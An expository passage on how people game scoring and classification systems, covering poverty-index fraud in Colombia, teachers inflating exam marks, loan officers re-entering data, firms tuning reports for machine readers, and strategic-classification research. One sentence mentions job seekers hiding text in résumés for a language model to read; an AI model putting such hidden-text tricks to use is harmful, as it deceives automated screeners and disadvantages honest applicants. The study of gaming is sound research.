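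In the 1990s Colombia began using a poverty index to decide who could receive welfare. Interviewers asked households about their housing, utilities, education, income and members, and a formula turned the answers into a score from 0 (the poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised health insurance. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, Camacho and Conover (2010) studied the scores of about 18 million people interviewed between 1994 and 2003. In the early years, the distribution showed no clear break at 47. The government explained the formula to municipal officials sometime after July 1997. From 1998 there were far fewer scores just above 47 than just below it, and the gap widened over the following years. The researchers roughly estimated that the scores of three million people had been altered.

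Camacho and Conover found evidence against two innocent explanations for the jump at 47, that the formula produces more scores below 47 than above it and that the recession of 1999 made people poorer. They counted how many of the roughly 16 billion possible combinations of answers lead to each score, and found no jump at 47. They also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to shape their answers. These scores had no jump at 47 either, even in 2003, after the recession. This is good evidence that the stakes mattered, since similar questions about similar households produced a jump only where health insurance depended on the answers.

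Much of the evidence points to cheating by officials rather than by households. About 415,000 people had answers suspiciously similar to those of others in the same municipality and month, and 97% of them scored below 47. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and gave all of them a score of 31. Local politicians stood to gain, because people who receive health insurance may vote for those who provided it. In the six months before a mayoral election, the drop at 47 was larger in places where the previous election had been close. At other times, the closeness of elections made no difference. Some households may have cheated too, and there were stories of people hiding their possessions or borrowing children.

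In New York, teachers inflated pupils' scores on the Regents exams, which pupils must pass to graduate from high school. Scores run from 0 to 100, with important cut-offs at 55 and 65, and for years teachers at the pupils' own schools marked the papers. In *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019) analysed 1.6 million exams from 2004 to 2010. They fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the cut-offs and used it to estimate how many exams would have received each score near the cut-offs without inflation. The actual numbers were lower than this estimate just below each cut-off and higher at or just above it. They concluded that teachers had inflated about 6% of all exams, and about 44% of those that would otherwise have narrowly missed a cut-off.

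Schools had to re-mark maths and science exams that scored between 60 and 64. When the state stopped this in 2011, score inflation fell by about 80%. It disappeared in 2012, when teachers from other schools, who didn't know the pupils, took over the marking, though the pupils presumably wanted to pass as much as before.

Dee and colleagues think that an important motive for the teachers was to spare pupils the consequences of failing. Inflation was no more common when teachers' pay or their school's reputation depended on results. Teachers inflated 60% of near misses in 2001 and 2002, before new rules held schools to account for their results, and 42% in 2008 to 2010, when those rules were in force. In an experiment that linked pay to results, they inflated 41% in schools that could earn a bonus and 44% in the others.

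The premise that the decision matters to the applicant is therefore too narrow, because a score can also go wrong when the decision matters to someone else who can change the input, such as a mayor who wants votes or a teacher who likes a pupil. The New York figures also show that people respond less reliably than in the game, where everyone who can gain from a change makes it. Teachers inflated fewer than half of the near misses, and the share ranged from 24% at the tenth-percentile school to 56% at the ninetieth.

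### A bank that moved its cut-off

The case of a large European bank is much closer to the lender's. The bank rated applicants for consumer loans from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using a logistic formula like the lender's to turn a sum of partial scores into a probability of default. Loan officers entered the data, and the system automatically rejected anyone whose rating was worse than the cut-off. Officers could not overrule the system, but they could change an entry and ask for a new rating. They earned a fee for each loan they made and lost nothing if the borrower defaulted.

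Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, obtained the records of 242,011 loan applications, including every attempt at a rating. Most officers didn't know that the bank kept the earlier attempts. Until the end of 2008, an application needed a rating of 14 or lower to pass. Officers made an average of 2.1 attempts for applications first rated 14 and 3.2 for those first rated 15. In January 2009 the bank lowered the cut-off to 11 because it was worried about the economy. Officers then made an average of 1.9 attempts for applications first rated 11 and 2.8 for those first rated 12. The bank changed nothing else about its ratings or bonuses at the time, so the cut-off is the most likely cause of the extra attempts.

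Among loans that ended up exactly at the new cut-off, 10.1% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of those with one or two. The first rating helped to predict default, but the change between the first and last ratings did not. If officers had been correcting honest mistakes, the corrected ratings should have predicted defaults at least as well as the first ones. This is direct evidence for the argument's conclusion, because loans with the same final rating carried different risks depending on how they had reached it. In a later version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimated that the officers' incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

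### What a change costs

The same cases show that people favour easy changes. In the Regents English exam, one extra point on an essay usually raised the final score by four. A teacher could therefore lift a pupil from 61 to the cut-off of 65 with one point, but had to change two essay marks for a pupil on 60. The pattern of missing scores suggests that teachers were much less willing to do this. Altering a multiple-choice answer is also harder to justify than marking an essay generously, and a 2001 chemistry exam with only multiple-choice questions showed some inflation, but much less than similar exams.

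At the bank, officers would have needed documents to add income or assets, but could lower a customer's recorded debts by leaving some out. In one case, an applicant with debts of €23,000 and a monthly income of €1,900 received a rating of 12, one step short of the cut-off. The officer raised the income to €1,950, cut the debts to €10,000, and got a rating of 11. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, saw the application fail again, put them back to €10,000 and made the loan. Across the bank, reductions in recorded debts and living costs were associated with more defaults. Officers made fewer scoring attempts for existing customers, whose ratings depended more on account activity that officers could not edit.

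People can often change what they report more easily than how they live. Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues (2020), in *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, tested this in Indonesia, where the government uses a census of household possessions to decide who gets aid. In randomly chosen provinces, the government added questions about flat-screen televisions and phone SIM cards to a census of 25 million households. In a separate survey six months later, households in those provinces reported owning fewer televisions, although the difference later faded. But television sales did not change, and neither did the number of SIM cards that people owned or reported. A household can leave a television out of its answers with almost no effort, whereas doing without one is a real sacrifice for only a chance of aid. The result suggests that such tests do little to distort what people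 buy, but it does not show that people answer truthfully.

How much effort or money a change takes also depends on how often people have to make it. Researchers usually assume that faking a quality is easier than acquiring it. Under that assumption, a purely self-interested applicant facing a single decision will always fake. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, modeled a series of tests with increasing difficulty and rewards. Faking helps only with the current test, while most of a person's real ability carries over to the next one. If the tests get harder in suitably small steps, real improvement can benefit people more than faking in the long run, even though each unit of improvement takes more effort. With a badly designed series, people with no real ability can still rise very high. The brother's help would be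 much less attractive if a lender checked card balances once a month for three years. At 20 a time, it would cost 720, more than the 600 of debt it hides.

Even when the stakes are high and changing the inputs is easy, people may not respond to a score until they know how it is calculated. In Colombia, health insurance depended on the index from the start, and officials could presumably have altered the answers as easily in 1995 as in 1999. But the break at 47 appeared only after the government showed officials the formula.

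## What people know or believe about the model

The refused applicant knew what to do because the lender had published the weights in its score. He could work out from them that using 30% of his card limit would get him past the cut-off, and he paid his balance down to 20% to be safe. Few people who are scored know this much. The argument depends on applicants having some idea of what raises the score, but that idea can be exact, roughly right or wrong.

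### Knowing, inferring and guessing

Someone who knows the rule can calculate the easiest change that will get the score they need. The Colombian officials could do this once the government had shown them how the poverty index worked.

Other people work out part of the rule from its results. Loan officers at the European bank could change an entry and see whether the application passed, so they didn't need the formula. An applicant could do the same if the lender offered a free online check. If the highest acceptable card balance were between 0% and 80% of the limit, four tries, each halving the range, would narrow it to within five points. People also learn from friends who have applied, paid advisers and online tips. Tips for job seekers now include hiding text in a résumé for a language model to read.

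Many applicants don't know the rule and have no results to learn from. They know only that a computer will help decide, so they rely on a general belief about what computers score highly. Experiments with job and college applications give evidence about these applicants, while company reports give evidence about people who know the rule or can learn from results.

### Company reports that machines read

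American public companies must file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which posts them on its EDGAR website. Some investment funds use software to read the reports and trade on the results, so a company has reason to care how a program will rate its wording. Luke Ellis, then chief executive of the investment firm Man Group, received coaching to avoid words and phrases that such programs might pick up.

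Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?*, tested whether companies in general do something similar. They first estimated which reports machines were likely to read. EDGAR's logs recorded the internet address behind every download from 2003 to mid-2017. The researchers counted an address as a machine on any day it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies, and they also counted the web crawlers that the logs identified. They then predicted each new report's machine readership from machine downloads of the same company's reports over the previous four quarters.

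Machine downloads grew from about 361,000 in 2003 to 165 million in 2016, when they made up 78% of all downloads. A download doesn't prove that a program analysed the text. But five of the ten investment institutions with the most machine downloads were quantitative hedge funds, which rely heavily on computer analysis to choose their trades.

At the time, a common way to judge the mood of a report was to count its negative words. Researchers had long taken these words from a general psychological dictionary developed at Harvard, which suits finance badly. For example, it counts "liability" as negative, although in a company report the word is usually an accounting term. In 2011 two finance scholars, Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald, published a list of negative words made for company reports, and it became the leading list for programs that count such words. A company could then count its own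 negative words much as an investor's program would.

Cao and colleagues compared reports filed up to 2010 with reports filed from 2012 onwards. After the list came out, companies that expected more machine readers cut the listed words more than other companies did. The average report has 16 listed words per thousand, and each standard deviation of expected machine readership was associated with an extra cut of about one word per thousand. Negative words from the older Harvard dictionary did not fall in the same way. In one of the two estimates they became slightly more common, as would happen if writers replaced listed words with synonyms from that dictionary. Across all reports, the words that companies dropped most included "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined".

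The comparison with the older dictionary is the best part of the evidence, because a company that had better news to report would probably have used fewer negative words from both dictionaries. The companies with the most and the fewest machine readers also moved in parallel until 2011, then diverged. The financial crisis might still explain some of the change, since companies had fewer disasters to describe as they recovered. The researchers therefore allowed for restated accounts, restructurings and forced departures of chief executives, and the result held. The 2011 starting point is inexact, because Loughran and McDonald had put their paper online in 2009, although few researchers cited it before 2011.

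The companies' responses also roughly matched their incentives. Those about to raise a lot of money had more to gain from a cheerful report and seem to have cut the listed words more, although this difference could be due to chance. Companies in industries with a high risk of lawsuits cut them less, presumably because playing down bad news could get them sued.

If companies choose their words to suit the list, investors should learn less from those words. Cao and colleagues found that the list predicted share returns less well after 2011. But patterns that predict returns often fade once researchers publish them, because investors start trading on them, so the decline can't be attributed to the companies' choice of words alone.

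Loughran and McDonald chose the words on their list themselves instead of having a model learn them, and any writer can look the words up. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is learned, and it takes account of word order and how words affect one another. Nobody can tell from its millions of fitted numbers which phrasing will score well, but Google published the model, so a company could run sentences through it and compare the results.

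The researchers tested whether companies adapted to BERT by using a version trained on financial text to find the negative sentences in the part of each annual report where managers discuss the year's results. The SEC had stopped publishing its download logs, so they used two other signs of machine readership. One was the share of a company's stock held by investment firms that had advertised jobs in AI. The other was the supply of people with computing degrees in the states where its investors had their headquarters. By either measure, companies with more machine readers cut their negative sentences more after BERT appeared.

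This evidence is weaker than that from the word list. The researchers left out 2018 and their data ended in 2019, so they had only one year of reports from after the release. They also had no second measure for comparison, like the Harvard dictionary. The version of BERT they used dates from 2020, so no company could have tested its 2019 report on it. Some companies may have tested drafts on similar programs, as a few press stories suggest. Others may just have become more careful about how they sounded.

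Managers also sounded more positive, according to speech-analysis software, when their companies' reports had more machine readers. Across 43,462 recorded conference calls with investors, each additional standard deviation of machine readership was associated with a tone 0.28 standard deviations more positive. This evidence includes no before-and-after comparison. Few managers could have known how such software rates a voice, so if they were adapting to it at all, many were probably acting on a hunch that machines, like people, rate confident speakers more highly.

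### What people think machines like

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) examines what people do when they know only that an AI will assess them. In twelve studies with 13,342 participants, people who expected an AI assessor presented themselves as more analytical than people who expected a human one.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached a task. The researchers told a random half that an AI would assess them and the rest that a person would, without describing the task. Participants then rated analytical statements such as "I would figure things out logically" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.00 with an AI assessor and 5.59 with a human one, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. If the ratings followed bell curves, a random member of the AI group would rate themselves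 as more analytical than a random member of the other group about 62% of the time. The AI group also rated themselves as less intuitive, at 4.20 compared with 4.82.

Adjusting an imaginary application has no consequences, so the researchers also told 1,789 people that their performance would determine whether they were admitted to a pool of research participants. Each person ranked eight personal attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least descriptive of themselves. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they all come first, 26 if they all come last, and 18 for an even mix. The median was 18 for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for those who expected an algorithm, a clear but small effect.

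The researchers also tried two versions of a real job advertisement on the freelancing site Upwork. Applicants rated themselves as more analytical when the advertisement said an AI would assess them (4.41 compared with 4.02 on a seven-point scale). There were only 278 applicants, and the researchers couldn't assign them to the two versions entirely at random.

A further study with 1,138 people included a group who described themselves without any assessment, which provides a nearly undistorted baseline. Their average analytical rating was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People adjusted their answers for both kinds of assessor, but more than twice as much for the AI. Each participant answered twice, several days apart, and some had a different assessor the second time. If an employer had required a rating above 6, 27%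 of the participants would have passed only with the AI assessor, though some of these cases presumably reflect ordinary day-to-day variation in people's answers.

Goergen and colleagues attribute the shift to a belief that AI gives more weight to analysis than to feelings and intuition. In the college study, participants agreed much more strongly that the assessor emphasised analytical qualities when it was an AI than when it was a human. To test whether this belief caused the shift, the researchers tried to change the belief. Participants who were asked to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong ranked their analytical attributes no higher than people with a human assessor did. In another study, participants who had to write down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition ranked their analytical attributes lower than people with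 a human assessor did. This is good evidence that the belief matters, although such a direct instruction may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

In a representative sample of 1,166 Americans, the effect did not differ significantly between people who scored high and low on a test of AI knowledge, or between frequent and infrequent users of AI. Age was the only characteristic that clearly mattered, with a stronger effect among younger people.

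The participants had no information about what the AI would reward, and their belief about it may well be wrong. For example, a hiring model trained on the records of good nurses might reward signs of warmth, and candidates who hid their warmth in the hope of a higher score would get a lower one.

The lender could face the same problem. Suppose an applicant has two cards with limits of 1,000 each and owes 400 on one. She uses 20% of her total limit, has one late payment and has been in her job for three years, so her score is 0.79. She has heard that lenders dislike people with many cards, so she closes the one with no balance before applying. She now uses 40% of her limit, so her score falls to 0.71 and the lender refuses her, although her finances are as sound as before.

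Loan applicants can make a model's features less informative without understanding the model. Accurate knowledge lets applicants who would default score above the cut-off. False beliefs can have the same effect, and can also lead the lender to reject applicants who would repay. A false belief does no harm if the model ignores the feature it concerns, or if everyone shifts by the same amount and the lender adjusts its threshold to match.

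### When applicants don't know the rule

In the game where the lender moves first, which Moritz Hardt helped introduce in 2015, applicants know the rule exactly and respond to it perfectly. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, argue that this assumption is unrealistic and that conclusions based on it can fail if it is even slightly wrong.

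One of their objections is that real data often lack the gap and spike that perfect responses would produce at a threshold. Another concerns what happens when the lender updates its rule. In the earlier threshold example, applicants repay if their true score is at least 0.5, and nobody is willing to raise their score by more than 0.2. If everyone responds perfectly, a threshold of 0.7 is stable, because the resulting applications give the lender no reason to change it.

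If one applicant in twenty never adjusts, the lender sees a few people with scores between 0.5 and 0.7, all of whom repay, so it lowers the threshold to 0.5. Nearly everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 then climbs to 0.5, gets a loan and defaults. The lender raises the threshold slightly to shut them out, but a new crowd gathers at the new threshold. This continues until the threshold is almost 0.6. By then about half of the crowd are good borrowers and, on its latest data, 0.5 looks better to the lender, so it returns to 0.5 and the cycle starts again. Jagadeesan and colleagues proved that no stable rule of this kind exists if any fraction of applicants, however small, fails to respond perfectly.

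They also showed that, across a broad range of assumptions about behaviour, assuming that applicants respond perfectly leads to the rule that places the greatest burden on good applicants. In the example, that rule is the threshold of 0.7, and the burden falls on good borrowers who start below it and have to reach it. They instead propose assuming that each applicant responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. The spike at the cut-off then becomes a low hump, and a small change in the threshold changes the applications only slightly. This makes stable rules easier to find, and the best rule places a smaller burden on good borrowers.

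In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) asked what happens if a decision-maker hides a rule and applicants try to learn it themselves. They define the "price of opacity" as the extra errors a strategy-robust rule makes when it is hidden rather than public, and they give conditions under which hiding it does harm.

In the threshold example, a public threshold of 0.7 leads to no errors. If the lender hides it and applicants believe it is 0.6, people who start between 0.5 and 0.6 climb only to 0.6, and people between 0.6 and 0.7 think they already qualify. The lender wrongly refuses both groups, which make up a fifth of applicants. Even if the lender knows what applicants believe and sets its secret threshold accordingly, it misjudges a tenth of applicants, because good and bad borrowers both end up at 0.6.

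Secrecy works much better if applicants believe the threshold is 0.5. Everyone between 0.3 and 0.5 then raises their score to exactly 0.5, and the lender can refuse them all by secretly requiring slightly more. The lender then makes almost no errors, and good borrowers spend nothing. But this lasts only until the refused applicants share their results. Whether a secret rule helps the lender depends on what applicants guess, which the lender doesn't control and may not know.

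Applicants may also be unsure of the rule rather than mistaken about it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) assumes that applicants assign a probability to each rule the decision-maker might be using. Suppose they think the threshold is 0.6 with 60% probability and 0.7 with 40% probability. Going from 0.6 to 0.7 costs half the value of the loan and adds only 40 percentage points to the chance of getting it, so people who start below 0.6 go no further than 0.6. If the threshold is 0.7, the lender wrongly refuses everyone who started between 0.5 and 0.62. The lender could avoid these errors by announcing the threshold. Cohen and colleagues proved that releasing some true information can make a decision-maker more accurate, even though it helps applicants manipulate their inputs.

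People may respond imperfectly even if they can see the rule. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) models applicants who misjudge how much each feature counts and so put too much effort into some and too little into others. Its user studies found signs of such misjudgements. These mistakes can leave the decision-maker better or worse off than if applicants were perfectly rational. The decision-maker may benefit when an applicant overrates a feature that is easy to fake and wastes effort that would otherwise have got him past the cut-off. It may lose out when an applicant overrates job tenure and neglects a card debt that he could have paid off for good.

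### Should the lender hide its rule?

Supporters of secrecy argue that people can't game a rule they don't know. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) describes how police forces, tax authorities, credit bureaus and insurers have used this argument. The American tax authority scores tax returns to decide which ones to audit, and keeps the formula and the scores secret. Its supporters reason that if taxpayers knew which kinds of return attract an audit, those who file other kinds could cheat more safely.

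The argument is somewhat stronger when a computer makes the decision. A trick that works on a widely used model can affect thousands of decisions instead of one interviewer's. An interviewer may also notice that every candidate has started wearing a suit and stop giving credit for it, whereas a model keeps giving the same score to the same input until someone changes the model.

In Colombia, the break in the scores appeared only after officials had seen the formula, which supports the case for secrecy. A field experiment in Kenya has since measured how much a decision-maker loses through transparency.

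The case for explanation is that secrecy also hides mistakes. An applicant who can see a lender's records can correct errors in them, and one who knows which factors count can challenge them or try to improve. Explanation also lets outsiders look for bias. In an example from Cofone and Strandburg, an employer prefers tall candidates for restocking shelves. A short candidate who learns this can't become taller, but she can challenge the preference by pointing out that the lower shelves need restocking too. American law already gives people who are refused credit some right to know why.

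They argue that disclosure enables harmful gaming only under fairly narrow conditions. The model must use features that are loosely tied to the target and easy to change, and applicants must know enough about how it combines them to tell which changes will work.

A decision-maker can therefore usually reveal the label its model predicts safely. Patients who learned that the American health score predicted spending could not have changed the hospital's choice of label, but they and their doctors could have asked whether spending was a good measure of illness. Decision-makers can often reveal where their data come from too, because most people can't tamper with a credit bureau's records.

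Cofone and Strandburg argue that a decision-maker can often publish its list of features if it keeps the weights secret. Without the weights, applicants don't know how much each change would help, and with a complex model they may have to change several features together.

This holds for some models but gives the lender little protection. The refused applicant can guess that a lower card balance looks better without knowing the weights. He could borrow 800 from his brother and clear the whole debt for a week. If the cost rises in proportion to the sum, this would cost him about 27 in interest and goodwill, compared with about 17 for the smallest repayment that would be enough. Not knowing the weights therefore costs him about 10, and the loan is worth 300 to him. Hiding the weights offers more protection if changes are expensive, or if a change that helps in one respect hurts in another.

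Cofone and Strandburg also think that people can seldom falsify the data in automated systems, because they usually play no part in recording it. But in Colombia and at the European bank, the officials and loan officers who recorded the data had their own reasons to alter it. A lender that considers only what applicants could do with a published formula would miss this risk. Its own staff may know the formula even if the lender never publishes it.

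Some people know more than others about a hidden rule. In *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning*, Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues (2022) modelled applicants who learn about a rule from acquaintances who have already faced it. Groups with different experiences then form different ideas of what counts. In lending, people whose friends and relatives have often borrowed would have a clearer idea of what to change than people whose families have rarely dealt with a bank. The researchers proved that the rule that most improves applicants' true quality overall can still lower it in some groups.

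The experiments on AI assessment suggest that even applicants who don't know the rule may act on what they imagine it to be. New York City, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require some organisations to tell people when they use AI to assess them. An employer that discloses only this tells applicants just enough to set off the shift towards analytical answers. Explaining what the system looks for might correct their belief, but it would also tell them what to fake. Goergen and colleagues recommend that organisations check for the effect in their own assessments, and leave open how fuller disclosure would change it.

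Decision-makers' warnings about gaming also deserve some suspicion because, as Cofone and Strandburg point out, secrecy can spare an organisation from having to defend a biased or careless rule. A feature is usually easier to game when its connection to the target is weaker, so the organisations with the most reason to fear gaming may also have the worst rules. Cofone and Strandburg describe a software company that screens candidates by whether they subscribe to computer magazines, which all candidates can do once they learn of the criterion. The company could keep the criterion secret, or it could switch to verified grades in software engineering courses and announce the change.

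Similarly, the lender could use the average daily card balance over the past year instead of hiding that it looks at the balance on a single day. Borrowing from a brother for a week would then lower the figure by only about one percentage point, even if every applicant knew how the lender calculated it.

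## Cosmetic change and real improvement

An applicant whose score depends on their average card balance over a year has to keep the balance low for months to raise the score, which may well improve their finances. The argument that scores get worse in use depends on the opposite assumption, that people raise their scores without changing the target.

### Fresh paint on a damp wall

The seller who paints over a damp wall fits this assumption. The damp stands for the target, the wall's surface for the features, and the surveyor for the model. Surveyors have found that stained walls are usually damp and clean ones usually dry. Paint breaks that link for one wall because it hides the stain but leaves the damp. The week's loan breaks the link between a low card balance and repayment in the same way. Both tricks also depend on price, since the seller would mend the wall if that cost less than painting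 it.

But some surface work also repairs the wall. If rain is getting in through cracked render, a seller who replaces the render removes both the stain and the damp. Similarly, the refused applicant could pay 600 off his card from his wages and keep the balance low. At 24% annual interest, he would save 12 a month, which he could put towards the loan.

Other changes make the true quality easier to see. A seller with a dry wall might scrub off an old tea stain that a surveyor would mistake for damp. The wall is no drier, but the surveyor now judges it correctly. If the refused applicant's one recorded late payment belonged to someone else with the same name, getting the credit bureau to delete it would raise his score from 0.52 to 0.67 and make it more accurate.

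Comparing the model to a surveyor also overstates what the model can do. A surveyor knows that water causes the stains and can press a damp meter against the wall if the paint looks suspiciously fresh. A learned model has only the features it receives and the correlations in its past cases, so it may give points for things that no surveyor would look at. If well-kept houses in its data tended to have brass door handles, it would give points for those handles, and a seller could raise the score by fitting them, without hiding anything.

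### Would the target have moved?

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2020) uses counterfactuals to distinguish improvement from gaming. It treats a change as an intervention, in which someone sets a feature to a new value from outside and only the things that feature causes change with it. The change is an improvement if the person's outcome would have been better with the new value. It is gaming, or a cosmetic change, if only the prediction would have been different.

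Among past borrowers with the refused applicant's record but a balance of 20%, about 79% repaid. If he lowers his balance to 20% for a week and changes nothing else, his chance of repaying is still 52%. The score gives the first probability, but once applicants respond to the score, the lender needs the second. If he pays the debt down for good, his chance might rise to 60%, because he saves interest but still has the tight budget that led to the debt. His score would then rise by 27 percentage points, of which 8 would reflect a real improvement in his chance of repaying. Many changes are probably part cosmetic and part real.

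Miller and colleagues also apply the definition to whole rules. A rule encourages improvement if the average target is higher after people respond than before, and otherwise it encourages gaming. A rule can meet this standard for improvement even when most responses are cosmetic. Suppose that 90 of every 100 people who respond make the cosmetic change of borrowing for a week, and the other 10 pay down their debts and gain 0.08 each. The average rises by 0.008, so the rule counts as encouraging improvement. A rule that nobody responds to counts as encouraging gaming, because its effect is zero. The other form of the definition is more useful to a lender, because it gives the average effect for people with a particular record.

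The same records can be consistent with either cosmetic change or real improvement. Miller and colleagues describe a software company that prefers candidates who contribute to open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and help write. Skilled engineers may enjoy contributing, or contributing may make people skilled. In both cases the company's records show that contributors are better engineers, but a candidate who contributes more in order to get the job becomes a better engineer only in the second case. Guesses about such questions are often wrong. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that rewarding punctuality doesn't make workers more productive, even though it sounds plausible that it would.

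A natural shortcut would be to score only the features that cause the target. Miller and colleagues show that this isn't necessary, because a rule that uses only a symptom can lead people to work on the cause. In their example a cause X raises the target Y, which raises a symptom Z, and the rule rewards Z alone. Let X be the money a household has left each month, Y its ability to repay, and Z a low card balance. The household raises X by a and Z by b, at a cost of

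0.625a² + 0.5b² − 0.5ab.

The last term makes it easier to do both together, since a household that keeps a budget has less trouble keeping its card balance low. If each unit of Z is worth 1, the household does best with b = 1.25 and a = 0.5. The household's ability to repay therefore rises by 0.5, even though the lender looks only at the balance.

If the last term is +0.5ab instead, the best choice is b = 1.25 and a = −0.5, so the ability to repay falls by 0.5. This could happen if households clear their cards with expensive short-term loans, whose instalments reduce the money they have left. Both versions have the same rule and causes, and differ only in the cost function.

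### Why good incentives require knowledge of causes

Miller and colleagues' main result is that designing incentives for improvement is at least as hard as working out what causes what. To prove this, they imagine a procedure that takes any set of records and any list of how hard each change is for people to make, and outputs either a rule that leads people to improve or a notice that no such rule exists.

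Suppose the lender knows that card debt and missed payments go together, but not which causes which. It asks the machine for a rule that will reduce missed payments, and specifies that people can freely change their card debt but nothing else. If debt causes missed payments, the machine returns a rule that leads people to change their debt and so miss fewer payments. If missed payments cause the debt, for instance through late fees, changing the debt won't reduce missed payments, and the machine reports failure. Either way, the lender learns which causes which. It could work out the direction of every cause in its data by asking one such question about each linked pair of variables.

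Past records alone generally can't determine these directions, so any machine of this kind needs other information too. The proof assumes that every cause can be changed in some way that improves its effect on average. This assumption holds for a broad class of models in which each variable is a function of its causes plus independent noise.

The theorem is less discouraging for a single lender, because the imaginary machine has to work for every target and every list of costs, while the lender has only one of each. The lender can also run experiments, such as helping randomly chosen customers pay down their debts and checking whether they default less. Miller and colleagues stress that they found no obstacle beyond the usual difficulty of learning causes from data. But a lender can't expect to find good incentives just by fitting a more accurate model to its 10,000 past loans.

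### Rules that reward the right effort

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) ask when a decision-maker who already knows what each action does can set a rule that leads people to choose the intended action.

"How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?" uses the example of a student with limited hours whose teacher sees only a test mark and a homework mark. Suppose an hour of study raises both marks by 2, an hour of cheating on the test raises only the test mark, by 3, and an hour of copying homework answers from the internet raises only the homework mark, by 3. If only the test counted, the student would cheat. But if the test and the homework each make up half of the grade, an hour of study adds 2 to the grade and an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. With these numbers, studying is the best use of time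 whenever the test makes up between a third and two-thirds of the grade.

Whether such a grading scheme exists depends on whether the student can earn the same marks in less time by cheating and copying. To match the marks from an hour of study, the student would need 40 minutes of cheating and 40 of copying, which takes longer than studying. If cheating and copying each added 5 marks an hour, the student could match those marks with 24 minutes of each and use the remaining 12 minutes to raise them further. Then no grading scheme could make the student study, unless it sometimes gave a lower grade for higher marks.

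Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the same test works for any number of actions and features. If people can't replace the desired effort with a smaller amount of other effort, some weighted sum of the features will lead them to make that effort. If no weighted sum can do this, neither can any more complicated rule in which better features never lower the score. Their proof allows for diminishing returns, which affect which weights are right but not whether such weights exist.

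The practical advice is to reward several features that the wanted action improves together, where each trick improves only one. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in, but better food raises both its ratings and its number of visitors. Keeping a monthly budget helps a borrower avoid late payments and keep a low card balance, whereas the brother's loan helps only with the balance. The lender already scores both, but it chose the weights that best predicted repayment among past borrowers, and those weights may not make budgeting worthwhile.

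Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that everyone has the same options and uses them perfectly. A student whose flatmate has all the homework answers might earn 10 marks an hour by copying, and the balanced grading scheme would fail for that student. The teacher also has to know what an hour of each activity achieves. Miller and colleagues point out that this is already knowledge about causes.

A decision-maker could instead use a rule that nobody can influence. A lender that scored applicants only on age would avoid gaming, but it would give them no reason to manage money better. Kleinberg and Raghavan think decision-makers shouldn't aim for this, because it gives up the chance to encourage useful effort.

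### Cramming, new cards and flattering résumés

The education scholar Daniel Koretz, whom Kleinberg and Raghavan quote, divides test preparation into seven kinds: working more effectively, teaching more, working harder, reallocation, alignment, coaching and cheating. Supporters of high-stakes tests hope for the first three. Cheating is plainly cosmetic, but reallocation, alignment and coaching are harder to classify as cosmetic or real.

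Suppose a syllabus has 100 topics, the exam always covers the same 40, and a pupil knows half of those 40 and half of the other 60. Before the exam she learns 15 more of the 40 and forgets 15 of the others. Her mark rises from 50% to about 88%, but she still knows only 50 topics. The change is cosmetic if the target is knowledge of the whole syllabus, even though she learned 15 topics properly, but it is an improvement if the target is knowledge of the 40 examined topics. Timing matters too. A pupil who learns the material the night before the exam and forgets it within a month has improved if the target is what she knows on the day, but not if it is what she will know next year. Someone has to decide exactly what the target is before the causal definition can be used to classify either case.

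The refused applicant could also raise his score by opening a second credit card with a limit of 2,000 and never using it. He would still owe 800, but out of a total limit of 3,000, or about 27%. His score would rise to 0.76, enough for the loan. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (Efthymiou, Podimata and colleagues, 2025) and *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) both give opening credit lines as an example of gaming, but neither measures the effect on repayment. The unused limit could help him through a month without work or tempt him into more debt. The change is cosmetic only if such effects are absent or cancel out.

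A change can also improve the target in a way the decision-maker would rather not encourage, so Efthymiou and colleagues separate whether a change is causal from whether it is desirable. In their example, medication and a better diet can both lower a patient's cholesterol and so the risk of heart disease, but a doctor may prefer the diet because medication can have serious side effects.

Some changes are worse than cosmetic because they improve the score but leave people worse off. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite Virginia Eubanks, who wrote about a tool that estimates the risk to children in a family. The tool counts the family's past use of public services, including food aid and public housing. Eubanks argued that families might avoid these services for fear of a high risk score.

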